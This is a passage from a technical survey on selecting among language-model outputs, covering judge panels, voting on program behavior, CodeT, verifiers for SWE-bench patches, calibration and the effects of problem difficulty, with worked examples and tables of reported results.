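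Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five open models to the six frontier judges. This raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%. In another of their experiments, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while majority decisions became less reliable, because errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges.

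Since company names are a poor guide to choosing panel members, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models respond to open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of responses together. If the combined file is much smaller than the two compressed separately, the models write in similar patterns. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance and 1 is the highest possible rate. The pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.17, and those that wrote most differently scored 0.09, which is still above chance. Similarity in meaning didn't predict shared errors. They didn't test whether panels chosen this way vote better.

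## Choosing among computer programs

Majority voting fails on programs if it compares them as text. Two correct programs can use different variable names, loops or algorithms, so all 50 candidates may have different text. Because software can run a program and record what it does, selection methods for code mostly compare behavior, as Liu's panel did.

### Voting by behavior

A vote by behavior has five steps:

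1. Sample N candidate programs.
2. Collect some inputs, either from the problem statement or by having a model write them. The vote doesn't need the correct outputs.
3. Run every program on every input, with a time limit, in a sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage). Record each output or error.
4. Group the programs whose results are identical on all inputs.
5. Return any program from the largest group.

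Suppose the task is to return the median of a list. This is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. Five programs run on three inputs:

| Program | [5, 1, 3] | [2, 8] | [4, 1, 3, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B (correct) | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| C (correct) | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 8 | 3 |

A, B and C form the largest group, so the vote returns one of them. D and E both wrongly return the upper of the two middle values instead of their average. If two more programs made that error, their group would be the largest and the vote would return one of them. If all the inputs had an odd length, the five programs would form a single group and the choice among them would be arbitrary.

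Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, tested how much the inputs matter by changing them while keeping the same 100 candidate programs for each problem. In one test on HumanEval+ with Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose from 86.6% with only the examples from the problem statement to 97.9% when a model first listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then wrote several of each. With the same inputs, accuracy never differed by more than 1.4 points between three rules for counting agreement.

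The paper also reports that voting by behavior beats a stricter form of majority voting by 19 to 52 points, but the stricter vote is a weak baseline because it discards any program that raises an error on any input, even an input that makes no sense for the task. If every program raises an error on at least one input, it returns nothing and scores zero. Jiang and colleagues' method also gives priority to programs that never raise an error, so the two differ mainly on problems where the baseline gives no answer. On MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems, the best of their three rules was between 1.4 points worse and 0.6 points better than returning the first program with valid syntax. The choice made little difference because the largest group usually contained at least 38 of the 50 candidates.

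Voting helps more when the candidates disagree. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 programs per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. A single program was right 30.8% of the time, the program chosen by voting 41.2% and the oracle selector's choice 48.9%, so voting closed 57% of the gap between a single program and the oracle. They used the benchmark's own test inputs, which are probably better than the inputs a user would have.

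Their rule also credits partial agreement by giving a program one point each time another program has the same output on an input. In the median example, A gets 6 points from B and C and 2 from D and E, for a total of 8, while D gets 6. This helps when correct programs differ on one unusual input, which would split them into separate groups under exact matching. It doesn't help when programs share errors, and Launer and colleagues found substantial agreement among wrong programs.

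The size of the largest group can also help a user decide whether to trust the result. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a system that declines to answer if the largest group contains less than a chosen share of the candidates. With a threshold of 70%, it would decline in the median example, where the largest group contains 60% of them.

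### Tests written by the model

A test adds an expected output to an input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had the same model write both the candidate programs and the tests. CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group a score:

number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass.

It then returns any program from the group with the highest score. One task was to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, for a score of 13,298. A group of 30 programs that wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold scored only 6,780 but passed 226 tests, so choosing by tests alone would have returned a wrong program.

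A wrong test can lead a selection rule to reject a correct program. Suppose the model writes a test for each of the three lists in the median example, but gives 8 as the expected output for [2, 8]. A, B and C all fail this test, so a rule that requires a program to pass every test would reject them. CodeT still chooses a correct program, because A, B and C pass two tests each and score 6 (3 × 2), while D and E also pass two each but score 4 (2 × 2). But if the model also makes this mistake on the last list and gives 3 as the expected output, D and E pass all three tests and score 6, while A, B and C pass one and score 3. Voting on outputs alone would still return a correct program, because it doesn't use the tests' expected outputs.

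CodeT assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent samples, but a model that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in both. The expected outputs still helped on average. On HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+, a single program from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was right 47.0% of the time. With 100 candidates, voting on outputs raised this to 55.1%, and CodeT raised it to 65.8%. The oracle selector would have scored 92.1%.

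Better tests can help a weak model considerably. On an earlier version of MBPP+, CodeT scored 34.4% when the small model InCoder-6B wrote both the programs and the tests, and 50.3% when code-davinci-002 wrote the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies CodeT's agreement rule to the tests and discards those it identifies as invalid.

### Confidence in a program

In its 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI generated 100 programs for each HumanEval problem and picked the one with the highest mean token log-probability. This raised accuracy from 37.7% to 44.5%. A selector that always picked a correct program when there was one would have reached 77.5%, so this method closed only 17% of the gap.

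The gain may be small partly because a single wrong token can break a program but barely changes its mean log-probability. In a program of 200 tokens, lowering one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.3 lowers the mean by 0.006. Lowering the probability of ten variable-name tokens from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers it by 0.029, although the names don't affect what the program does.

A model can also state its confidence as a number after writing a program. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, studied these numbers in Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning. After training with GRPO, the model gave correct and incorrect programs the same few confidence values. If four correct and four incorrect programs all have a stated confidence of 0.95, a selector has to choose at random. The values also clustered after training with RLCR and DCPO, although both methods reward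 accurate confidence. With DCPO, half of the programs had the same top value.

The stated values were already clustered in the untrained model, so reinforcement learning didn't create this problem. The values were still informative, with an AUROC on code of 0.690 before training and 0.753 after GRPO.

The token probabilities behind a stated confidence contain more information than the number itself. Suppose a model writes 0.9 after each of two programs, but gave the digit 9 a probability of 0.9 in one case and 0.6 in the other, with the rest on the digit 5. The expected values are 0.86 and 0.74, so the two programs are no longer tied. Using such averages raised the GRPO model's AUROC from 0.753 to 0.833 without further training. Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, trains the relative probability of two reserved tokens to match correctness, and reached an AUROC of 0.869 in one training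 run. These figures pool programs from many problems, so they are mainly evidence about which programs to trust, and less about which to choose for a given problem.

### Patches for real software

Most professional programming means changing an existing repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. An AI agent gets a description of an issue, explores the repository, runs commands and submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the files. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such issues from GitHub. It grades patches with tests that are hidden from the agent and that a user with a new issue does not have.

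Verifiers for patches either read the code or run it. A reading verifier scores a patch after reading it, often along with the agent's record of its reasoning, commands and results. A test-running verifier writes new tests, runs them along with the project's existing ones, and counts how many each patch passes.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of verifier on the same 26 patches per issue and found that they have different weaknesses. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones, so many patches tied. For a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The reading verifier rarely produces ties, but the agent's comments can mislead it. When it accepted one wrong patch, it gave the most attention to passages where the agent wrote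 that the fix worked. However, overall accuracy fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when the verifier read only the patch, without the agent's record.

Their combined verifier first keeps the patches with the highest reading scores, then discards those that do worst on the project's existing tests. It returns the remaining patch with the highest total of new tests passed plus reading score. Since the reading score is between 0 and 1, it mainly breaks ties in this last step. If two remaining patches each pass seven new tests and have reading scores of 0.4 and 0.9, the verifier chooses the one with 0.9. A patch that passes eight new tests is still rejected if its reading score is too low for the first step.

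*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested a reading verifier that uses a checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes the checklist, then GPT-5 marks each item for each patch. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to read the agent's full record. This table shows percent accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, using the best verifier of each kind. The selectors in each row chose from the same patches.

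| Study and patch generator | Patches per issue | Single patch | Running tests | Reading | Both | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 40.6 | not tested | 51.4 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6 | 49.0 | 54.2 | not tested | 65.6 |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 62.0 | not tested | not reported |
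| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 74.6 | not tested | not reported |

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the combination closed 55% of the gap between a single patch and the oracle, while running tests closed 31% and reading 28%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the checklist closed 56% and tests 36%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the tests and the checklist, so a stronger model doesn't explain the difference between them. But it may explain part of the gain over a single patch, because Claude and GPT-5 are much stronger than the Qwen models that wrote the patches.

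Picking the patch whose text was most similar to the others raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 39.6% to 47.6%, almost as much as running tests did. Comparing text works better for patches than for whole programs because patches for one issue often change the same few lines.

Shum and colleagues compared their new reading verifier with older test-running ones, so their rows are weaker evidence that reading is better than running tests. For Qwen3-Coder-Max, choosing with three of the four older verifiers they tested, including both reading ones, was less accurate than taking a single patch. One likely reason is that the agent's records were too long for the older reading verifiers, most of which could take only about 32,000 tokens. With that limit, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of the records and selected a correct patch 67.4% of the time. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them,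 and its accuracy rose to 74.4%.

Test-running verifiers have also improved. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps revising the tests until at least one passes on some patches and fails on others. A model then uses that difference to choose a patch. With patches from four agents, this solved 84.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.6% for the best earlier test-based method and 79.2% for a single agent. Without the repeated revisions, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, which was worse than using the single agent with no selection.

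Frontier models have less room for improvement on this benchmark, but selection still recovers only a small part of it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one patch per issue from each of three models, whose average accuracy was 76.1%. The verifier's choices were right 78.2% of the time and the oracle would have scored 84.4%, so the verifier closed 25% of the gap between the average and the oracle. It beat the best of the three models by 1.4 points, or seven issues.

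Reading verifiers are also unreliable for judging whether a patch is good enough to use. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured AUROC on patches pooled from many SWE-bench Verified issues. Four older trained verifiers scored between 0.486 and 0.667, and four general models prompted without verifier training scored between 0.694 and 0.759. Their own verifier scored 0.810, but it uses the official solution as an input, which a user with a new issue wouldn't have.

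### What passing tests can hide

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how well agents' tests separate right patches from wrong ones, using 82,579 patches for 619 issues. A patch counts as right if it passes the official tests. These are the results for three of the agents:

| Test writer | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
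| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected more wrong patches than any other agent's tests, but they also rejected about half of the right ones. If one patch in ten is right and these rates apply to every issue, a patch that passes its tests is right about a third of the time. Its tests reproduced the bug and classified every patch correctly on 9.2% of the issues, the best result of the 12 agents. The benchmark leaves out issues where agents consistently wrote tests that reproduced the bug, so agents' tests would probably do better on typical issues.

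A verifier can reject more wrong patches without rejecting more right ones. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) compared two versions of a verifier on a fixed set of patches. The version trained by reinforcement learning rejected 87.4% of the wrong patches, while the version trained only on examples rejected 73.0%. The reinforcement-learning version also accepted more of the right patches.

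Some errors in these measurements come from unclear specifications. One issue, about a setting that lists the addresses the web server Caddy should use, didn't specify the order of the addresses or whether an empty list should produce an error message. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests didn't check the order, but the official tests do, so its tests accepted a patch that counted as wrong. Its tests also required an error message for an empty list, which the official tests don't check, so they rejected a patch that counted as right.

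An unclear specification can also cause voting to select a wrong program. One HumanEval problem says to sort a list in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd. This was meant as the sum of the first and last values. Three programs computed that sum and passed 158 of the model's tests, for a CodeT score of 474. Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552, so CodeT returned a wrong program. More samples wouldn't settle what the user meant, but a system could show the user an input on which the two groups disagree and ask which output is right.

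Other faults don't affect ordinary outputs. Suppose a program builds a database query by pasting in a name the user types. It returns the right record for every ordinary name, so it passes ordinary tests and is grouped with the correct programs in a vote. But an attacker can type text that the database runs as a command, and only a test designed as an attack would expose this. Jiang and colleagues' method returns the shortest program in the winning group, which could make the problem worse by favoring programs without safety checks.

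Faults that make software hard to maintain, such as duplicated code or needless renaming, may not change any output, so a verifier has to read the code to find them. Raghavendra and colleagues' checklists include items on unnecessary edits and weakened tests. When a patch passed the official tests but did poorly on the checklist, GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed items to be useful criticism, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% to be of little use, for instance because they required one particular fix. SWE-bench Verified grades patches only by tests, so the accuracies in the earlier table don't reflect whether a verifier avoids faults that the tests miss.

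### Choosing when the tests are weak

For short programs, agreement in behavior is the signal that depends least on good tests. It needs varied inputs but no expected outputs, so a wrong expected output can't affect it. It still fails when most of the candidates are based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

For patches, the evidence favors a verifier that reads the code, supplemented by any available tests. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, adding only the project's existing tests to this verifier raised accuracy from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding model-written tests raised it to 51.0%. These tests were weak, but they corrected some of the verifier's mistakes.

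A reading verifier's approval is less reliable on difficult issues. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested model judges on patches from 35 agents for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. A judge could be highly accurate on successful patches and still accept many failed ones. The judges were much more likely to accept a failed patch when no other agent had solved the issue than when all the others had. For three of the judges, the difference was 38 to 48 percentage points. On the same issue, the judges also tended to accept failed patches from stronger agents more often than those from weaker agents.

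## What happens to each signal as problems get harder

A selector is right less often on harder problems, but its signal isn't always the cause. Fewer pools of candidate answers contain a correct one, correct answers are rarer in the pools that do, and the signal may get worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. These three effects are worth measuring separately because more sampling can help when a pool has no correct answer, while poor ranking needs a better signal.

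A hypothetical verifier accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, however hard the problem is. Given eight candidate solutions, the selector returns one at random from those the verifier accepts, or from all eight if it accepts none.

| Right candidates out of 8 | Random pick | With the verifier | Share of the gap closed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 91% | 81% | 0.85 |
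| 2 | 25% | 77% | 69% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 58% | 52% | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | undefined |

The verifier is equally good at telling right from wrong whenever the pool has both, but the share of the gap closed falls from 81% to 52%. This happens because a pool with only one right candidate has seven wrong ones that the verifier could accept by mistake, instead of four. If a study reported only accuracy, or only the share of the gap closed, readers could think the verifier had become worse at telling right from wrong.

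### Measuring the signal by itself

A test that separates the effects has five steps:

1. Sample two sets of candidates for each problem. Use the first set only to estimate pass@1, and sort the problems into bands by that estimate, such as below 10%, 10% to 30%, and above 30%.
2. In the second set, count the problems with no right candidate, and keep those with both right and wrong ones.
3. Compute AUROC within each of these problems and average it over the band.
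4. Run the selector on the same problems and compute the share of the gap closed.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole problems, because candidates for the same problem aren't independent evidence.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) evaluates trace confidence with this kind of within-problem AUROC. It includes only traces that reached an answer, since a trace that ran out of tokens is an obvious failure. It also removes the part of each score that the trace's length predicts, so a score can't do well just by penalizing long traces.

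The first step needs its own candidates because luck would otherwise affect the sorting. A problem with a pass@1 of 20% produces no right answer in eight attempts 17% of the time. If the same eight candidates were also used to sort problems by difficulty, a problem with no right answers would land among the hardest and then drop out of the comparison.

Even with separate sets, the hardest band gives the least information. At a pass@1 of 2%, only 28% of pools with 16 candidates contain a right answer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) sampled eight answers from the small model Qwen3-1.7B for each of 5,584 MATH training problems. On 1,758 problems, at most three of the eight were right, and on 823 of those, none were. A researcher would therefore learn nothing from almost half of the hard problems about how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and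 the remaining problems are the easier ones in the group.

Lucky answers cause another distortion. Suppose 1% of samples reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. These make up 2% of right answers on a problem with a pass@1 of 50%, but 50% on a problem with a pass@1 of 2%. A verifier that rejects them for their bad reasoning will seem worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on hard problems, so someone should read a sample of the "right" solutions in the hardest band.

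### The same verdict is worth less on a hard problem

The *base rate* is the share of answers that are right before any check. The earlier formula for precision assumed that every right answer passes. For a verifier that accepts a fraction t of right answers and f of wrong ones, precision at base rate p is

pt / (pt + f(1 − p)).

The verifier in the example, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, has a precision of 89% when half of the answers are right. When only one in twenty is right, its precision is 30%, because out of 1,000 answers it accepts 40 of the 50 right ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones.

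The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 8 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19. To reach 89% precision at the lower base rate, the verifier would have to accept only about one in 190 wrong answers.

A calibrated score has the same problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor found this with a verifier that their company, FuturixAI, built from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to estimate the probability that a final answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labeled answers to MATH problems; 36% of the answers were right. They then used it as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on the 1,758 hard problems. Its scores there averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers it scored were right.

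With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepted 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. About 58% of the accepted answers were right. If half of all the answers had been right, that figure would have been 87% at the same acceptance rates.

If only the base rate has changed, the user can correct the scores by converting each one to odds and multiplying by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. That ratio is (0.17/0.83)/(0.36/0.64), or 0.36, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.77 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.27. The user has to know the new base rate, which normally requires some hard problems with known answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labeled hard answers. In their test on programming answers, a refit of that size lowered the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

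The correction doesn't change the order of the candidates, so it helps in deciding whether to trust an answer but not in choosing one. The ranking results are harder to interpret. The verifier's AUROC was 0.956 on all the training problems and 0.89 on the hard ones, but both figures pool answers from many problems. The drop could therefore come from the hard set's narrower range of difficulty rather than from worse ranking within each problem.

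They also report that when exactly one of eight answers to a problem was right, the verifier gave it the highest score 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. That closes 53% of the gap between random and perfect selection, a good result for pools in which a majority vote would often fail. But the verifier is about 15 times larger than the model it was checking, and its training data probably included many MATH problems.

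### Verifiers reject more right answers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the third effect. They used 15 models, mostly open ones with 2 to 72 billion parameters, as both generators and generative verifiers. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average pass@1 of all 15 models. Each verifier judged eight solutions per problem from each generator, four right and four wrong where possible, which mostly removed the influence of the base rate.

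Verifiers accepted a steadily smaller share of the right solutions from the easiest quarter of problems to the hardest. The share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. One likely reason they accepted fewer right solutions is that a verifier often solves the problem again in its critique. If it makes a mistake, it rejects a right answer for disagreeing with its own.

In the example, suppose the share of right answers accepted falls from 80% to 50% on hard problems. At a base rate of one in twenty, precision then drops from 30% to 21%. This is much smaller than the drop from 89% to 30% that the lower base rate had already caused. But when the goal is to pick one answer, rejecting the only right candidate leaves only wrong ones to choose from.

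The rejection rate may not stay stable for code, because the judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* often accepted failed patches on the hardest issues.

Zhou and colleagues found that the errors of strong generators are substantially harder to detect than those of weak ones. If a user switches from a model that is right on 5% of hard problems to one that is right on 10%, the verifier might accept 20% of the wrong answers instead of 10%. The user would then get more right answers, but the share of accepted answers that are right would rise only from 30% to 31%.

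A stronger verifier doesn't always help. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at checking solutions. On easy problems the extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. In some of these cases, GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B.

### Easy labels, hard problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of training a verifier on easy problems and using it on hard ones. They trained generators and verifiers from Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. They used labeled solutions only from levels 1 to 3 of MATH and tested the models on all five levels.

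Weighting the votes by the verifier's scores beat majority voting on levels 4 and 5, by a larger margin than on the easier levels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later survey, reports a gain of 8% to 10% on the harder problems. Over all levels, the 34-billion-parameter models reached 52.5% with 1,024 candidates per problem, while majority voting over 256 candidates reached 46.0%.

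One problem from level 5, the highest difficulty rating, shows how this can work. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel one kilometer and 90 seconds to travel down a hallway at the same speed, and the task is to find the hallway's length in meters. The most common answer, with 139 votes, was 36, which comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 and ignoring the units. The right answer, 10, had 99 votes. The verifier's scores added up to 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the right one, so the weighted vote was correct. Despite its rating, the problem requires converting units, a skill that easy problems teach.

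Improving the generator on hard problems was more difficult. Sun and colleagues used a verifier trained on easy problems to provide the reward for reinforcement learning on questions from all levels. The 7-billion-parameter model's single-answer accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3 (41 more problems), but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5 (7 more problems). When the model started from better training solutions, it gained 3 of the 262 problems on the hard levels.

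They also trained outcome verifiers on introductory programming problems from the APPS benchmark and used them to choose among 16 programs. The figures make it possible to calculate the share of the gap closed at each difficulty:

| Generator and problems | Single program | Verifier's choice | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34B, introductory (100) | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 44% |
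| 34B, interview (300) | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 41% |
| 34B, competition (100) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 17% |
| 7B, introductory (100) | 11.0% | 19.0% | 39.0% | 29% |
| 7B, interview (300) | 1.6% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 43% |
| 7B, competition (100) | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 50% |

From introductory to interview problems, the verifier's share stays about the same for one generator and rises for the other, while coverage falls by more than half for both. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from pools with no right program, which no selector can fix. The competition rows are almost meaningless because each depends on six problems. The other shares are rough too, since the paper's tables give different figures for single-program accuracy, such as 19% and 21% for the larger model on introductory problems.

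### Where the transfer breaks down

Later tests were less encouraging. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, process verifiers trained on GSM8K or MATH lose accuracy on AIME-level problems. New figures for ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step, show how large the loss can be. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their verifier with the 7-billion-parameter version of Zhang and colleagues' process verifier and with an ordinary Qwen model the same size as their own. The scores are F1, and the last two columns both cover olympiad-level problems.

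| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process verifier, 7B | 81.1 | 77.3 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Ordinary model as judge, 27B | 72.5 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's verifier | 81.6 | 79.9 | 73.6 | 73.7 |

The small process verifier matches the new one on grade-school problems but scores 9 points lower on Omni-MATH. Longer solutions could explain part of the fall in scores, since they have more steps where the first error might be. A change in the share of flawed solutions can't explain the fall, because F1 here combines separate accuracies for flawed and sound solutions.

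A verifier can also fail on problems of a familiar difficulty when the generator is new. Xie and colleagues used the Math-Shepherd verifier, whose training data came from GSM8K and MATH, to choose among eight solutions from newer Qwen2.5 models. Gaokao is the Chinese college entrance exam, and Minerva Math has university-level questions. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Generator and selector | GSM8K | MATH | Gaokao | Minerva Math |
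|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, majority voting | 86.0 | 74.0 | 66.5 | 38.6 |
| 3B, Math-Shepherd | 86.6 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 33.8 |
| 7B, majority voting | 92.9 | 78.6 | 70.1 | 46.7 |
| 7B, Math-Shepherd | 93.2 | 76.6 | 67.0 | 44.8 |

The verifier does slightly better than voting on grade-school problems and worse on all the harder ones. Its largest loss, 10.4 points, is on MATH, which it was trained on, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the failure. Automatic step labels are also less accurate on harder problems, and the newer generators write solutions unlike those in the verifier's training data.

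Generative verifiers, which write a critique, seem to transfer to harder problems better than discriminative ones. In one comparison listed in the survey, verifiers trained on grade-school problems chose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro. On GSM8K, the generative verifier chose correctly 93.4% of the time and the discriminative verifier about 91%. On the harder MATH-500, the generative verifier's advantage more than doubled, with 44.6% correct against about 39%.

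Liu and colleagues also tested how well general models judge solutions without any verifier training. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Model | Solves AIME 2024 | Judges MATH-500 | Judges OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91.6 | 96.5 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0 | 92.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 76.7 | 90.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 88.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 73.5 | 54.7 |

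All five judge the harder solutions less accurately, but the two strongest lose about 12 points while the others lose 19 to 24. Being able to solve hard problems helps, but GPT-4o judges olympiad solutions better than Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen3-8B is far better at solving AIME problems. The table reports plain accuracy, so some of the decline could come from a different mix of right and wrong solutions in the two sets.

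### Where voting stops working

For majority voting, difficulty matters through two quantities, pass@1 and how far the wrong answers agree. Let p be pass@1 and s the share of wrong answers that go to the most popular one. With many samples, the right answer wins if p is larger than s(1 − p), which means

p > s / (1 + s).

If the most common wrong answer accounts for a tenth of the errors, voting works on problems with a pass@1 above 9%. That threshold rises to 33% if the answer accounts for half the errors, and to 50% if it accounts for all of them. Voting is less accurate on a harder benchmark because more of the problems are below their thresholds.

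Reasoning models may have a higher threshold because their wrong answers are more alike. For one Qwen3 model, Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers are identical at 0.30 without reasoning and 0.49 with it. This chance is a lower limit on s, so on a problem with those values, the threshold would be at least 23% without reasoning and at least 33% with it, although reasoning also raises pass@1.

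Accuracies by benchmark are only a rough substitute for accuracies by difficulty band. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, voting with a 32-billion-parameter generator scored 94.1% on GSM8K, 79.2% on MATH, 73.8% on Gaokao and 53.3% on Minerva Math. We can't tell from these figures whether voting helped less on the harder sets or started from a lower accuracy, because they don't include each problem's pass@1.

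### Confidence falls too slowly

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in language models. They asked eleven models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to state their confidence on six sets of questions. The average confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right.

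One of the sets, LifeEval, varies difficulty without changing the type of question. The model gets a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and must guess the age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability that the guess is close enough. Between the 20-year and 1-year ranges, that probability fell by 82 points, from 92.0% to 9.6%, while the models' average confidence fell by only 46 points, from 80.5% to 34.2%.

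Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grows as the best achievable probability falls. A value of 0 means that confidence falls by the same amount as that probability, and a value of 1 means that confidence doesn't change. The average was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with difficulty.

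Confidence is probably more reliable on LifeEval than in mathematics. Each LifeEval question states the range, so a model can assign low confidence when a narrow range, such as one year, makes a correct guess unlikely. A mathematics problem, however, may look routine but contain a trap. The effect also concerns the level of confidence rather than the ranking of candidates, so it matters mainly for deciding whether to trust an answer.

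A user could compensate for overconfidence by first estimating how hard the problem is. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested which signals from one model predict how many other models fail on a problem. It used 500 problems from each of two competition mathematics collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the signal orders the problems exactly by difficulty and 0 means no relationship.

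| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP | Both, only problems the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 |
| Spread of sampled answers | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 |

The first signal is how often a model's answers agree across seven rewordings of a problem. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly answered a question about complex numbers that three quarters of the models missed. But on the seven rewordings, it chose the right option twice and the same wrong option three times, and the program couldn't extract an answer from the other two responses. Only 4 of the 21 pairs of responses agreed, which was a useful warning even though the original answer was right.

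Token entropy, one of the scores behind trace confidence, is a weak indicator of a problem's difficulty. It may still help pick an answer, because Bao and colleagues compared different problems, not candidate answers to the same problem. Disagreement across rewordings of a problem could indicate the base rate of correct answers, while another signal picks among the candidates.

### Confidence on specialist medical questions

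The sharpest decline in the confidence signal comes from medicine. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that search the medical literature only when a model is unsure. Five large models rated their confidence on 200 questions from each of three sets. MedQA has questions from the US medical licensing exam, and MedXpertQA has specialist questions with ten options. The last column shows accuracy, and the others show AUROC.

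| Model | MedQA | MMLU-Pro medical | MedXpertQA | Accuracy on MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.869 | 0.649 | 0.614 | 57.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.842 | 0.627 | 0.538 | 45.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.815 | 0.674 | 0.532 | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.542 | 0.485 | 0.408 | 41.0% |
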